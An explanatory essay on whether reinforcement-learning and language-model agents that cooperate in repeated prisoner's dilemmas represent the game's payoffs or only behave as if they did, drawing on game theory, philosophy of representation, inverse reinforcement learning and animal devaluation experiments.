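# Do learned agents that cooperate represent the payoffs of the game?

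## What is a social dilemma, and what could a cooperating agent know about it?

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. A game here is any situation where what one party gets depends on what the others do, so the term covers shared fisheries and arms treaties as well as laboratory tasks with points. Economists, biologists and philosophers have long used such games to study how cooperation survives among self-interested parties. Computer scientists now use them to study learning agents, which are programs that act, observe what follows and change their behaviour accordingly. Some of these agents learn to cooperate. They may do so by computing with the payoffs, the numbers that give the worth of each outcome, or by following a learned rule that leads to high payoffs but makes no reference to them. Agents of either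 kind can behave identically over a run of ordinary rounds.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working for the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) recounts. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), neither seeing the other's choice first. With the values that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made common, a player receives:

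| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The co-player is the other agent in the game, whether partner or opponent. Each player receives T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (the "sucker's" payoff) for cooperating alone. The payoff structure is the full table of what each player receives for each combination of actions.

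The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. If the co-player cooperates, defecting brings 5 instead of 3; if the co-player defects, it brings 1 instead of 0. So defection is better whatever the co-player does, but two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3. Researchers often add a second condition, 2R > T + S. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) explain in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that without it, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating every round. In this game, taking turns averages 2.5 a round for each player, against 3 for steady cooperation.

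*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a wider definition of "social dilemma", which requires only greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). This definition includes the Stag Hunt, where cooperation is less of a puzzle because an agent that expects its co-player to cooperate has nothing to gain by defecting.

### When cooperation can last

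A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once. In theory, repeating the game for a known number of rounds doesn't change this. Both players defect in the last round because no later round can be affected, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Most work therefore leaves the number of rounds open. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, called the continuation probability, so the expected length is 1/(1−δ) rounds, which is two rounds at δ = 0.5 and ten at δ = 0.9. A player who values each later round at δ times the one before faces mathematically the same problem.

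Suppose now that the co-player plays grim trigger: it cooperates until the other player defects once, and defects forever after. A player who always cooperates against it expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

A player who defects at once gets T, and from then on faces permanent defection, to which the best reply is defection (P beats S). That comes to

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ).

Waiting and defecting later changes nothing in the comparison, since each round of unbroken cooperation leaves the player in the same position as the first. Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1−δ) gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

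δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the standard payoffs, this threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.5, cooperation and defection are each worth 6. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14; at δ = 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 and defection about 5.3.

S does not appear in the condition, because a player who is certain of facing grim trigger never expects to be exploited. Few players have that certainty. If the co-player is as likely to always defect as to play grim trigger, cooperating is the better choice only if δ reaches a higher threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette also give this threshold, which is 0.6 for these payoffs. Even when δ is far above both thresholds, cooperation is not guaranteed. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither gains by changing strategy alone.

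People's choices partly follow this threshold, and they follow it more closely with experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers with 2,415 subjects, most of whom played several repeated games in succession. In the opening round of their first game, 34% cooperated where δ was too low to sustain cooperation and 51% where it was high enough. By the seventh game, the figures were 14% and 49%. Subjects may have become better at calculating with practice or formed habits based on which moves had been rewarded. The percentages are consistent with both explanations, and the same ambiguity arises with machines.

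### Strategies without payoffs in them

A strategy for a repeated game is a rule that takes the history of play and returns a probability for each action. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines it in just this way, with the two players' past actions as the only input. A handful of strategies recur throughout the literature:

- **Always-cooperate** and **always-defect** ignore the history.
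- **Tit-for-tat** cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that Axelrod organised.
- **Grim trigger** cooperates until the co-player defects and never cooperates again.
- **Win-stay lose-shift**, also known as Pavlov, cooperates if the two players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different ones, which lets a pair of such players return to cooperation after a mistake.

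All of them need at most one round of memory. Five probabilities specify any such strategy: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) states this format most clearly, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) lists several of the familiar cases. In the table, the player's own move comes first, so CD means "I cooperated, the co-player defected".

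| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Grim trigger needs to remember only the previous round, even though it defects forever once the co-player has defected. It responds to the co-player's first defection by defecting in the next round, and after that it keeps defecting because its own last move was a defection.

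None of the five numbers is defined in terms of payoffs, although some papers write as if they were. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) describes the probabilities as responses to the payoff that the player received in the previous round. The name "win-stay lose-shift" also refers to payoffs, since a "win" is T or R and a "loss" is P or S. This causes no confusion in the standard game because each outcome has its own payoff, so "after receiving 5" and "after defecting against a cooperator" refer to the same rounds. The payoff is only a label for the outcome, and if T rose from 5 to 50, the row in the table would stay the same.

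A player can also respond to the size of its payoff, for example by repeating its last move if it received more than 2 points and switching otherwise. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it behaves exactly like win-stay lose-shift played from a fixed table. Changing the payoffs can distinguish such agents. If P rises to 2.5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but after mutual defection the player with the fixed table returns to cooperation, while the other keeps defecting because 2.5 exceeds its threshold.

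In an intermediate case, a strategy is derived from the payoffs but does not contain them. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, is tit-for-tat that overlooks some defections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the right rate of overlooking them as the smaller of 1 − (T−R)/(R−S) and (R−P)/(T−P), which is one third for the standard payoffs (the entry prints 25%, which does not match its formula). Calculating this rate requires all four payoffs, but the finished strategy contains only the result, one third, and would keep using it in a game where the right rate was different.

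### Reward, policy and value

In place of this working-out, learning agents usually use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the reward is the payoff the agent collects each round. The agent's policy maps what it has observed to the probabilities of its actions, so the five numbers above are a policy. A value function estimates how much reward the agent will collect in the long run from a given situation, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, describe a loop in which the agent acts on its current policy, receives a reward, and updates the policy so that actions with higher estimated value become more likely.

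In Q-learning, one of the two methods they study, the agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each pair of observation and action. After every step it moves the relevant entry a little towards

r + γ × (the highest value listed for the next observation),

where r is the reward just received. It mostly picks the action with the higher entry and now and then picks at random, to explore. An agent that observes only the last round's outcome needs eight entries, two actions for each of four outcomes. It never receives the payoff table, only one reward at a time.

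If two such agents have both settled on grim trigger, with γ = 0.9 and the standard payoffs, then two of each agent's eight entries apply after mutual cooperation: 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting. These are the same sums as before, with γ in place of δ. Neither number is a payoff, because each combines immediate and discounted future rewards, which depend on how the co-player behaves. An entry of 30 could also come from a reward of 1.5 and a γ of 0.95. The entries still depend on the payoffs, and would change if the payoffs changed and the agent kept learning. The policy read from them keeps only which of the two entries is larger. In actor–critic learning, the second method that Geng and colleagues use, the agent stores the policy (the actor) separately from the value function (the critic), and after training it can play with the actor alone.

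The analysis by Geng and colleagues also shows that a payoff condition can govern what agents learn even when the agents have no access to it. In the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs the player c and gives the co-player b, the grim-trigger threshold (T−R)/(T−P) reduces to c/b. They derive γ > c/b as the condition under which two Q-learners can settle on grim trigger, though they add that this strategy becomes unstable when γ is large and exploration is rare. The ratio c/b is part of the theorist's description of the learning and need not correspond to any entry in either agent's Q-table.

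A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text, and developers usually train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, for purposes that have little to do with matrix games. An experimenter typically writes the rules and the four payoffs into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input, and asks for a move. "You get 5 points" is only text here, with no reward signal after it, and the network's weights don't change between rounds. But because the payoffs are part of the policy's input, the policy can vary with them, which is impossible for an agent whose only input is the last round's moves. It may not vary with them, though, because the model could answer from what it learned in training. A Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma" returned 62,000 results in 2025, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so a model's training text very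 likely included the game many times, often with these same numbers and with advice on how to play.

### Four things an agent might know

"Knowing the payoffs" can therefore mean several things, and they differ in how much they demand of the agent.

At the least, a cooperating agent could know the rewards it has received. Two grim-trigger players who start by cooperating receive 3 every round and never receive 5, 1 or 0. Their record is equally consistent with T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, being 5 or 2. They could not tell from it that defecting would earn more in the short run, or that they were in a dilemma at all. An agent observes the other payoffs only if it or its co-player sometimes defects.

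An agent might also know its own payoff table, which gives what it would get for each combination of actions, including those that have never occurred. This is enough for much of game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument for defecting in a single round requires only that each player know its own payoffs. The grim-trigger threshold also uses only the player's own payoffs (T, R and P), together with δ and an assumption about how the co-player behaves.

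An agent needs its co-player's payoff table when it has to predict the co-player's behaviour from motives. Suppose the row player has the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but the column player gets only 2 for defecting alone. Column now does best by matching Row, getting 3 rather than 2 if Row cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if Row defects. Column therefore can't choose its best move from its own table alone. If it also has Row's table and assumes Row is rational, it can work out that Row will defect and that it should defect too. Both players get 1, as in the ordinary dilemma, but Column needs both tables to choose its move.

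Last, an agent could know what kind of game the two tables make together. This depends on how the payoffs relate to each other, and an agent could know either the relation or the payoffs without the other. It might correctly classify a situation as a prisoner's dilemma but not know whether δ = 0.5 is enough to sustain cooperation, since that depends on the sizes of the payoffs. Another agent might know both tables but never have compared them.

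Experimenters can vary some of this knowledge directly. In *A Description-Experience Gap in Social Interactions* (2014), Martin and colleagues had pairs of people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma under four levels of information. At the lowest level, players saw only their own actions and outcomes and did not know that another person was involved. At the next level, they knew about the other person but did not see that person's actions or outcomes. A simple reinforcement learner has much the same information as players at the lowest level.

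In richer environments, the rules don't include a payoff table. Leibo and colleagues trained agents in Gathering, a grid game where two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other player for a while. An agent received 1 for each apple and nothing for a hit. To find out what sort of dilemma this was, the researchers matched policies that had turned out peaceful or aggressive against each other and used the total rewards as R, S, T and P. The result was a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers had to compare whole policies to learn this, and an agent that had only ever collected apples would have had to do something equivalent to know what kind of game it was in.

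Payoffs can shape a policy without being part of it, and the clearest case involves no individual learning. Nowak simulated populations whose members each had a strategy with two rounds of memory, written as sixteen probabilities. After playing, a member compared its payoff with that of a random other member, and was more likely to copy the other's strategy the better the other had done. Some members took up a random new strategy instead. In all 289 two-player games he tried, including prisoner's dilemmas, large populations reached the highest average payoff available. They cooperated or took turns, depending on which gave the higher average payoff. The payoffs affected the strategies only through copying, and every strategy that spread was still a list of sixteen probabilities.

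We therefore have to ask whether a cooperating agent represents the payoffs of its game separately for the learning process and the trained policy. For the learning process, we ask which of the four kinds of information it used and whether it could have led to cooperation with less. For the trained policy, we ask whether anything inside it carries information about the payoffs and whether the agent cooperates because of that information.

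## What is the difference between representing payoffs and behaving as if one did?

An observer can often predict an agent's moves by assuming it wants high payoffs and knows how to get them. Some economists and philosophers think an agent needs little more than this predictability to count as having preferences and beliefs. Their view leads to a functional account, which describes how an agent's behaviour depends on its inputs and makes no claim about its internal states. Others say that an agent represents the payoffs only if something inside it stands for them and guides its choices.

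A single example can show where these views disagree. Suppose an agent learns tit-for-tat through reward training against a mix of co-players, in a game with the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9. Its developers then switch learning off, leaving only tit-for-tat's row of five probabilities. The payoffs shaped those probabilities, but it is unclear whether the agent represents the payoffs.

### Maximising "as if"

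The best-known defence of ignoring internal mechanisms is the economist Milton Friedman's 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Friedman (1966) argues that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the balls' paths. The leaves on a tree lie as if each one sought the most sunlight and could move at once to any free position. Firms behave as if they knew their costs and demand exactly and maximised their returns. Friedman explains the firms' behaviour by a kind of natural selection. A firm may set its prices by habit or by chance, but it prospers only if the result resembles what a maximiser would do. Reward training acts on a policy in much the same way. Friedman adds that a hypothesis must include the circumstances in which it works, and the leaves show why. If someone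 suddenly shaded the south side of the tree, the hypothesis would predict that the leaves move to the north side at once, but real leaves would have to grow there, which takes time.

Leonard Savage gave "as if" a mathematical form in 1954. In his framework, an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. If an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms (one is that whoever prefers f to g and g to h also prefers f to h), then there are a probability function p and a utility function u such that the agent prefers f to g exactly when

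Σ p(s)u(f(s)) > Σ p(s)u(g(s)),

where the sums run over the states s. The preferences fix u except for its zero point and unit, so utilities of 5, 3, 1 and 0 describe the same agent as 11, 7, 3 and 1. This result is called a representation theorem, but here the word means only that p and u summarise the preferences. The agent need not have an internal state that stands for either.

Savage's theorem requires preferences among all possible acts, but the tit-for-tat agent's table gives only its move in the first round and after each of four outcomes. Many combinations of belief and utility fit so few choices. For example, an agent that gets a utility of 1 for copying its co-player's last move and 0 for anything else would also play tit-for-tat, though its utility doesn't depend on the game's payoffs.

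The more natural hypothesis, that the agent maximises its payoff, fits worse. Suppose the agent expects its co-player to play tit-for-tat as well. After mutual defection, cooperating brings 0 now and restores cooperation from the next round, which is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27. Defecting for good is worth only 10. A maximiser would therefore cooperate, but tit-for-tat defects. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes never reach mutual defection, so someone watching them would not see this discrepancy. An observer who did see it could still make the hypothesis fit at that point by assuming the agent has a different belief, since defection is the right move for an agent that expects its co-player to defect forever.

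The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this kind of prediction "the intentional stance". *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) summarises his position that any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) sets a stricter standard, using the example of a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Copying the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If it shows five black bars with a few stray dots, "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy. On this view, beliefs are real because attributing them to people makes a description of their behaviour far shorter.

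By this standard, the payoffs add nothing to a description of the tit-for-tat agent. Copying out its moves over 1,000 rounds takes 1,000 bits, but anyone who has the co-player's moves can reproduce them from the rule "cooperate first, then copy". Adding the four payoffs lengthens the description without improving the predictions. But if an agent played a hundred games with different payoffs and adjusted to each, one sentence about maximising payoffs could replace a hundred separate tables. Dennett's account therefore gives a reason to treat the two agents differently without looking inside either.

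### Are utilities real?

Economists have long had a version of this dispute about utility. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that the preferences and beliefs in social-scientific theories merely re-describe people's behaviour. Mentalism holds that they are real phenomena, like electrons and other things that scientists accept without observing. Dietrich and List defend mentalism because they think it fits the best scientific practice. They reject explaining behaviour by brain processes instead, so a mentalist of their kind need not show where a utility is stored.

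Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the mentalist reading for describing how agents choose, but argues that we cannot do without the behaviourist reading when the theory is meant to guide choice. What a trained agent contains is a descriptive question, so on his view, saying that the tit-for-tat agent has utilities of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is a claim about its psychology, and it could be false even if it predicted every move. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, disagrees. She argues that even people who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should read the preferences in a decision model as facts about choice. On her view, a utility function that fitted tit-for-tat would summarise its moves without identifying what produces them.

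### What a representation has to do

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argues that anyone who calls an internal state a representation must say what it does in the system that makes it one. He calls this the job description challenge. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a state meets the challenge if treating it as a representation explains how the system solves its problems. Many classical computer models of reasoning meet it because they contain a model of the situation and run it to predict what would happen.

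A state does not count as a representation merely because something in the world reliably causes it. Ramsey (2009), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, a chapter of the same book, contrasts such "receptors", which he regards as relays or triggers, with the representations in classical models. The tit-for-tat agent has a receptor for defection: the co-player's defection sets an internal state, and that state sets off a defection in return. It has no such state for the payoffs. Suppose instead that an agent held numbers for T, R and P, used them to work out what cooperating and defecting would each bring, and chose the action with the larger sum. Those numbers would count as representations, because we could not explain why the agent's arithmetic led to good choices without saying that they stood for payoffs.

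*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) gives an account of representation whose two main parts are task functions and exploitable relations. A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly, from various starting points and despite disturbances, because evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival has stabilised it. Deliberate design also counts. An exploitable relation is one such as a correlation between an internal state and something in the environment. The state represents that thing if the correlation helps explain how the system achieves the outcome.

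Shea illustrates this with a machine that moves along a line and needs to recharge. One register records its position and another holds a target position. The machine subtracts one from the other and drives its wheels until the difference is zero. In one version, the target changes at random until the machine reaches a power source, which fixes the target at that place. From then on, the machine returns there from wherever someone puts it. It gets there because the registers are correct, and if noise disturbs the position register, the error explains why the machine stops in the wrong place.

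Earning high rewards could be a task function of the tit-for-tat agent, since learning stabilised its behaviour and the table does reasonably well against several kinds of co-player. But Shea's account also requires a state that correlates with the payoffs and helps the agent earn those rewards. The agent's record of the last round correlates only with moves, so if anything in the agent represents the payoffs, it must be the five numbers.

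### Three demands on a neural network

We can't tell by inspection whether a neural network policy represents payoffs or only behaves as if it did, because its decisions depend on thousands of activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for whether a set of activations represents a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the rest of the network must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. When applied to payoffs, each criterion is stricter than the one before.

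An agent contains information about the payoffs if a researcher can decode them from its internal state, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that learns to read a quantity from a network's activations. This criterion is easy to meet, since a network that receives the four payoffs as input will probably carry them in its early layers even if it always plays tit-for-tat. The plain tit-for-tat table fails even this criterion, because its payoffs are the same in every round and no state inside it could vary with them.

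To test whether a network uses payoff information, a researcher can remove that information from its activations, change the rest as little as possible, and see whether the network does worse. Removing it would make no difference to the network that always plays tit-for-tat.

The third demand is that an error should be able to explain a mistaken action. Suppose an agent that compares the two sums faces a grim-trigger player at δ = 0.4, and its internal value for T is 4 when the true value is 5. It values cooperation at 5 and defection at about 4.7, so it cooperates, although defection is actually worth about 5.7. The wrong value for T explains the worse choice, and if a researcher corrected it, the agent should defect.

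Information by itself can't account for this kind of error. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post on interpreting neural networks, argues that a state must be able to be wrong "by its own lights", without an outside interpreter to say what it should have been. If only T varied during training, a state that tracked T would have tracked T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, just as well. If R now rises from 3 to 4 and the state stays the same, it is right if it represents T and wrong if it represents T − R. Knowing that the network uses the state doesn't tell us which of the two it represents. Shea would ask which correlation explains the success that learning stabilised, but the training history may not give an answer here.

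*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third demand, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to robust success in a particular domain. For example, at δ = 0.9 the agent with the wrong value for T puts defection at 13 instead of 14, but it still chooses correctly because cooperation is worth 30. This is a good reason not to require that errors affect the choice in any particular game, but a weaker reason to stop requiring that an error would lead to a bad choice in some game. The paper also criticizes Harding for tying representation to a particular task, because this makes the resulting claims less general. For instance, a language model might use its information about T when it describes a game but not when it picks a move.

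*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four criteria for judging whether an internal state of a language model is similar to a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. It draws on experiments that show the limits of relying on any one of them. For payoffs, accuracy would mean that the state generally matches the true values. Coherence would rule out a model that ranked T above R, R above P, and P above T. Uniformity would require the same internal code whether the prompt mentioned points or years in prison, and use would require the model's choice to depend on that state.

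| Agent | Can a researcher decode the payoffs? | Does the agent use them? | Can an error explain a mistaken move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat table | No | No | No |
| Network that receives the payoffs but always plays tit-for-tat | Yes | No | No |
| Network that uses a state tracking both T and T − R | Yes | Yes | Only if something settles which it represents |
| Agent that compares the two sums | Yes | Yes | Yes |

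### Does training put the payoffs into the policy?

The tit-for-tat table depends on the payoffs, since the same training would have produced always-defect if the payoff for defection had been high enough. The best argument that this dependence makes the table a representation of the payoffs is an analogy with Shea's machine. The machine's target register also stays fixed once learning is over, but it still represents the location of the power source, because learning set its value and the machine succeeds because that value matches the location. Learning also set the table's five probabilities, and the agent does well because they suit the game. Across many training runs with different payoffs, the tables would correlate with the payoffs.

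Generous tit-for-tat strengthens this argument, because the best rate at which to overlook defections depends on the sizes of the payoffs. If the payoffs change and the agent's rate doesn't, the agent forgives too often or too rarely and loses points. The rate then looks like an outdated representation of the payoffs, which explains the agent's mistake.

The best argument on the other side is that something can suit its surroundings without representing them. Dennett writes that rules of thought that persist because they work well no more need explicit representation than the principles of aerodynamics do in the design of birds' wings. A wing that works badly in thin air is poorly suited to it, and saying that the wing misrepresents the air's density would add nothing. Likewise, a forgiveness rate that suited an earlier game can be a poor fit for a new one without misrepresenting its payoffs.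 Shea himself notes that an organism can learn from a reinforcer without representing it, and that explaining its behaviour by learning does not presuppose such representations.

The two systems also use their stored values differently. The machine combines its target with its current position, so the same target can send it any distance left or right, and changing the target redirects all its movements. Each entry in the tit-for-tat table is already an instruction for one outcome, and the agent never combines it with anything to work out a move. The table also contains little information about the payoffs, since countless payoff structures could have led to it. Even generous tit-for-tat's rate of one third stays the same if P falls from 1 to 0.5. If these numbers had any content, it would be something like "reciprocating works well here", without values for T, R, P or S.

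The second argument is the more convincing one for tit-for-tat. Training history can help determine what an internal state represents, but only if the agent has a state that functions as a representation. A researcher with many trained tables could infer something about the games they were trained on, much as a geologist can infer past weather from rocks, but the agent makes no such inference. Generous tit-for-tat is closer to the borderline, and someone who accepts receptors as representations could reasonably count its forgiveness rate as carrying a little information about the payoffs.

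### Is the dispute only about words?

An agent that represents the payoffs and one that only seems to behave as if it did will often act differently when the payoffs change. Suppose that P rises from 1 to 2.9. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but against a grim-trigger player at δ = 0.9, defecting is now worth 5 + 26.1 = 31.1, and cooperating is still worth 30. An agent that compares the sums will defect as soon as it learns the new value. The tit-for-tat table has no input for the new value and will still cooperate, so it was wrong to say that the table behaved as if it represented the payoffs. This is the idea behind the revaluation test, which changes the payoffs without giving the agent new experience.

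A defender of "as if" could reply that the description covers only the original payoffs. Friedman would allow this, as long as that limit was part of the hypothesis. But the description then gives no reason to expect the agent to behave sensibly in any other game, and people usually ask whether an agent represents the payoffs because they want to know how it will behave in other games.

Changing the payoffs can't distinguish every pair of agents. A lookup table could list the right move for every combination of four payoffs. If the payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are 14,641 combinations, including those that aren't prisoner's dilemmas. Within that range, the table could behave exactly like an agent that calculates its move. A behaviourist would see no difference between them, and it isn't clear that every mentalist would either. Functionalists define mental states by their causal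 role, and *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a reply to Dietrich and List, argues that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, a functionalist can't distinguish these two agents any more than a behaviourist can.

Ramsey and Shea can still tell the two agents apart, because their accounts depend on how an agent arrives at its moves. If a researcher changes the calculating agent's stored value for T, its choices can change after every history, whereas changing one entry in the lookup table affects only one case. So two agents can behave identically under changed payoffs but differently when someone alters their insides. Some theorems link behavior more closely to representation by showing that a researcher can recover a model of the environment from the choices of a sufficiently adaptable agent, but the agent need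 not use that model.

Dennett raises a harder problem by imagining two observers who interpret the same woman's beliefs differently. Each predicts her behaviour well in the long run and dismisses the failures as noise, but they disagree in some crucial cases, including whether she will kill herself. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right about her beliefs, even after one of those predictions comes true. A similar problem could arise with an agent that responds to payoffs only some of the time, which one researcher might describe as a maximiser that makes mistakes and another as a tit-for-tat player that sometimes departs from its rule.

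Researchers have an advantage over Brown and Jones because they can choose payoffs for which the two descriptions disagree, run the same agent thousands of times, and change its activations. If the descriptions still did equally well after these tests, the choice between them would be a matter of convenience.

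## Which tests can tell the two apart?

Watching two agents cooperate in every round reveals very little about whether they represent the payoffs. Against a cooperator, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all make the same moves, and so does an agent that calculates the payoffs before each round. Watching for longer doesn't help, because these strategies differ only after a defection, and none occurs.

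An experimenter who controls the co-player can make it defect and watch how the agent responds. One defection is enough to distinguish always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and a second can distinguish grim trigger from win-stay lose-shift. With enough interventions, the experimenter can estimate all five probabilities of a one-round-memory strategy. But these probabilities describe only the agent's policy, and an agent that calculates its moves could produce the same five.

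### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning takes an agent's behaviour in a known environment and looks for a reward function that would make this behaviour optimal or nearly optimal. Many reward functions usually fit. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. If an agent always cooperates with a grim-trigger player at δ = 0.9, we can infer only that 10R is at least as large as both T + 9P and T + 9S, and infinitely many sets of payoffs meet that condition.

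An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward, because the frequency of its mistakes shows how much better one action is than another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) analyses such agents, which choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how strongly value guides the choice. Even with unlimited data, the reward remains ambiguous. One source of the ambiguity is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every situation and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation) to every reward. This leaves the gaps between the values of the available actions unchanged.

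In the game against grim trigger with γ = 0.9, let Φ be 5 while the co-player is still cooperating and 0 once it has stopped. R becomes 3 + 4.5 − 5 = 2.5, T becomes 5 + 0 − 5 = 0, and P and S stay at 1 and 0. Cooperating is now worth 25 instead of 30, and defecting is worth 9 instead of 14. The gap is still 16, so the agent would behave identically, including in the mistakes it makes. But T is now lower than R, so an agent no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. No amount of data from this pairing would show whether the agent's reward includes a temptation to defect.

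Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. That would work here, because an agent with T = 5 would defect against a co-player that always cooperates, and an agent with T = 0 would not. A larger problem is that the method assumes the agent is pursuing some reward, so it would find a reward function even for a tit-for-tat table.

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a model of this kind to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public-goods games. Each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot, which is multiplied and divided equally. Contributing helps the group but costs the contributor more than it returns. The researchers grouped players by how their contributions changed over time, then modelled each player as switching between hidden "intentions",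 which are reward functions inferred from play. Adding a second intention improved the fit the most. The model classed 21.4% of the players as "Switchers", who changed intention in 39–48% of rounds. Switchers made up 41% of players in the seven-round games and none of those in the thirty-round games.

In this functional account, an "intention" summarises a player's contributions and those of the rest of the group, and it need not correspond to anything in the player's head. Someone who tossed a coin every round would also switch about half the time. Hausladen and colleagues interpret the switching as experimentation rather than noise. They may be right, but they also acknowledge that similar contribution paths may have different motives.

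### What rats do when the food turns bad

A rat that presses a lever for food may expect the food, or it may press out of habit. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated these explanations by changing how much the rats valued the food. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and received another food for free. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. In a test where the lever delivered nothing, rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls.

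This design depends on the lever giving no food during the test. If pressing had still produced food, the rats could have learned from its taste that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Because it produced none, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that the lever brings this food, and that this food is now bad.

In later experiments, rats responded to the change in value after moderate training but kept pressing the lever after extensive training, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. The same lever press can therefore begin as a choice based on its outcome and become a habit.

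An animal can also fail the test for other reasons. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar solution, then made them ill with an injection. The rats immediately performed the second action less, but they performed the first less only if they had tasted the solution again before the test. An experimenter who measured only the first action, in rats that had not tasted the solution again, might have concluded that they did not represent the outcome. Similarly, a trained network with no input for payoffs will fail a revaluation test unless the experimenter provides information about the change in some other way.

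### Stored values and calculated ones

Reinforcement-learning theory explains the two kinds of rat with two kinds of algorithm. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes both. A model-free learner, such as a Q-learner, stores only estimates of total future reward. A model-based learner stores the immediate reward for each action and what happens next, and calculates the total when it has to choose. If one reward changes, the model-based learner can use the new reward immediately. The model-free learner, whatever its learning rate, has to experience the path from the choice to the changed reward before its stored value for that choice is correct.

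A revaluation test for cooperation needs a game in which changing one payoff changes the best move. Suppose the co-player plays grim trigger, δ = 0.6, and the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The game lasts 2.5 rounds on average, so cooperating is worth 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. Defecting earns 5 in the first round and P, the payoff for mutual defection, in the 1.5 rounds expected after it. When P is 1, defecting is worth 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, so cooperating is better. When P is 2, defecting is worth 5 + 3 = 8, so defecting is better. The best move changes when P passes 5/3, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma throughout.

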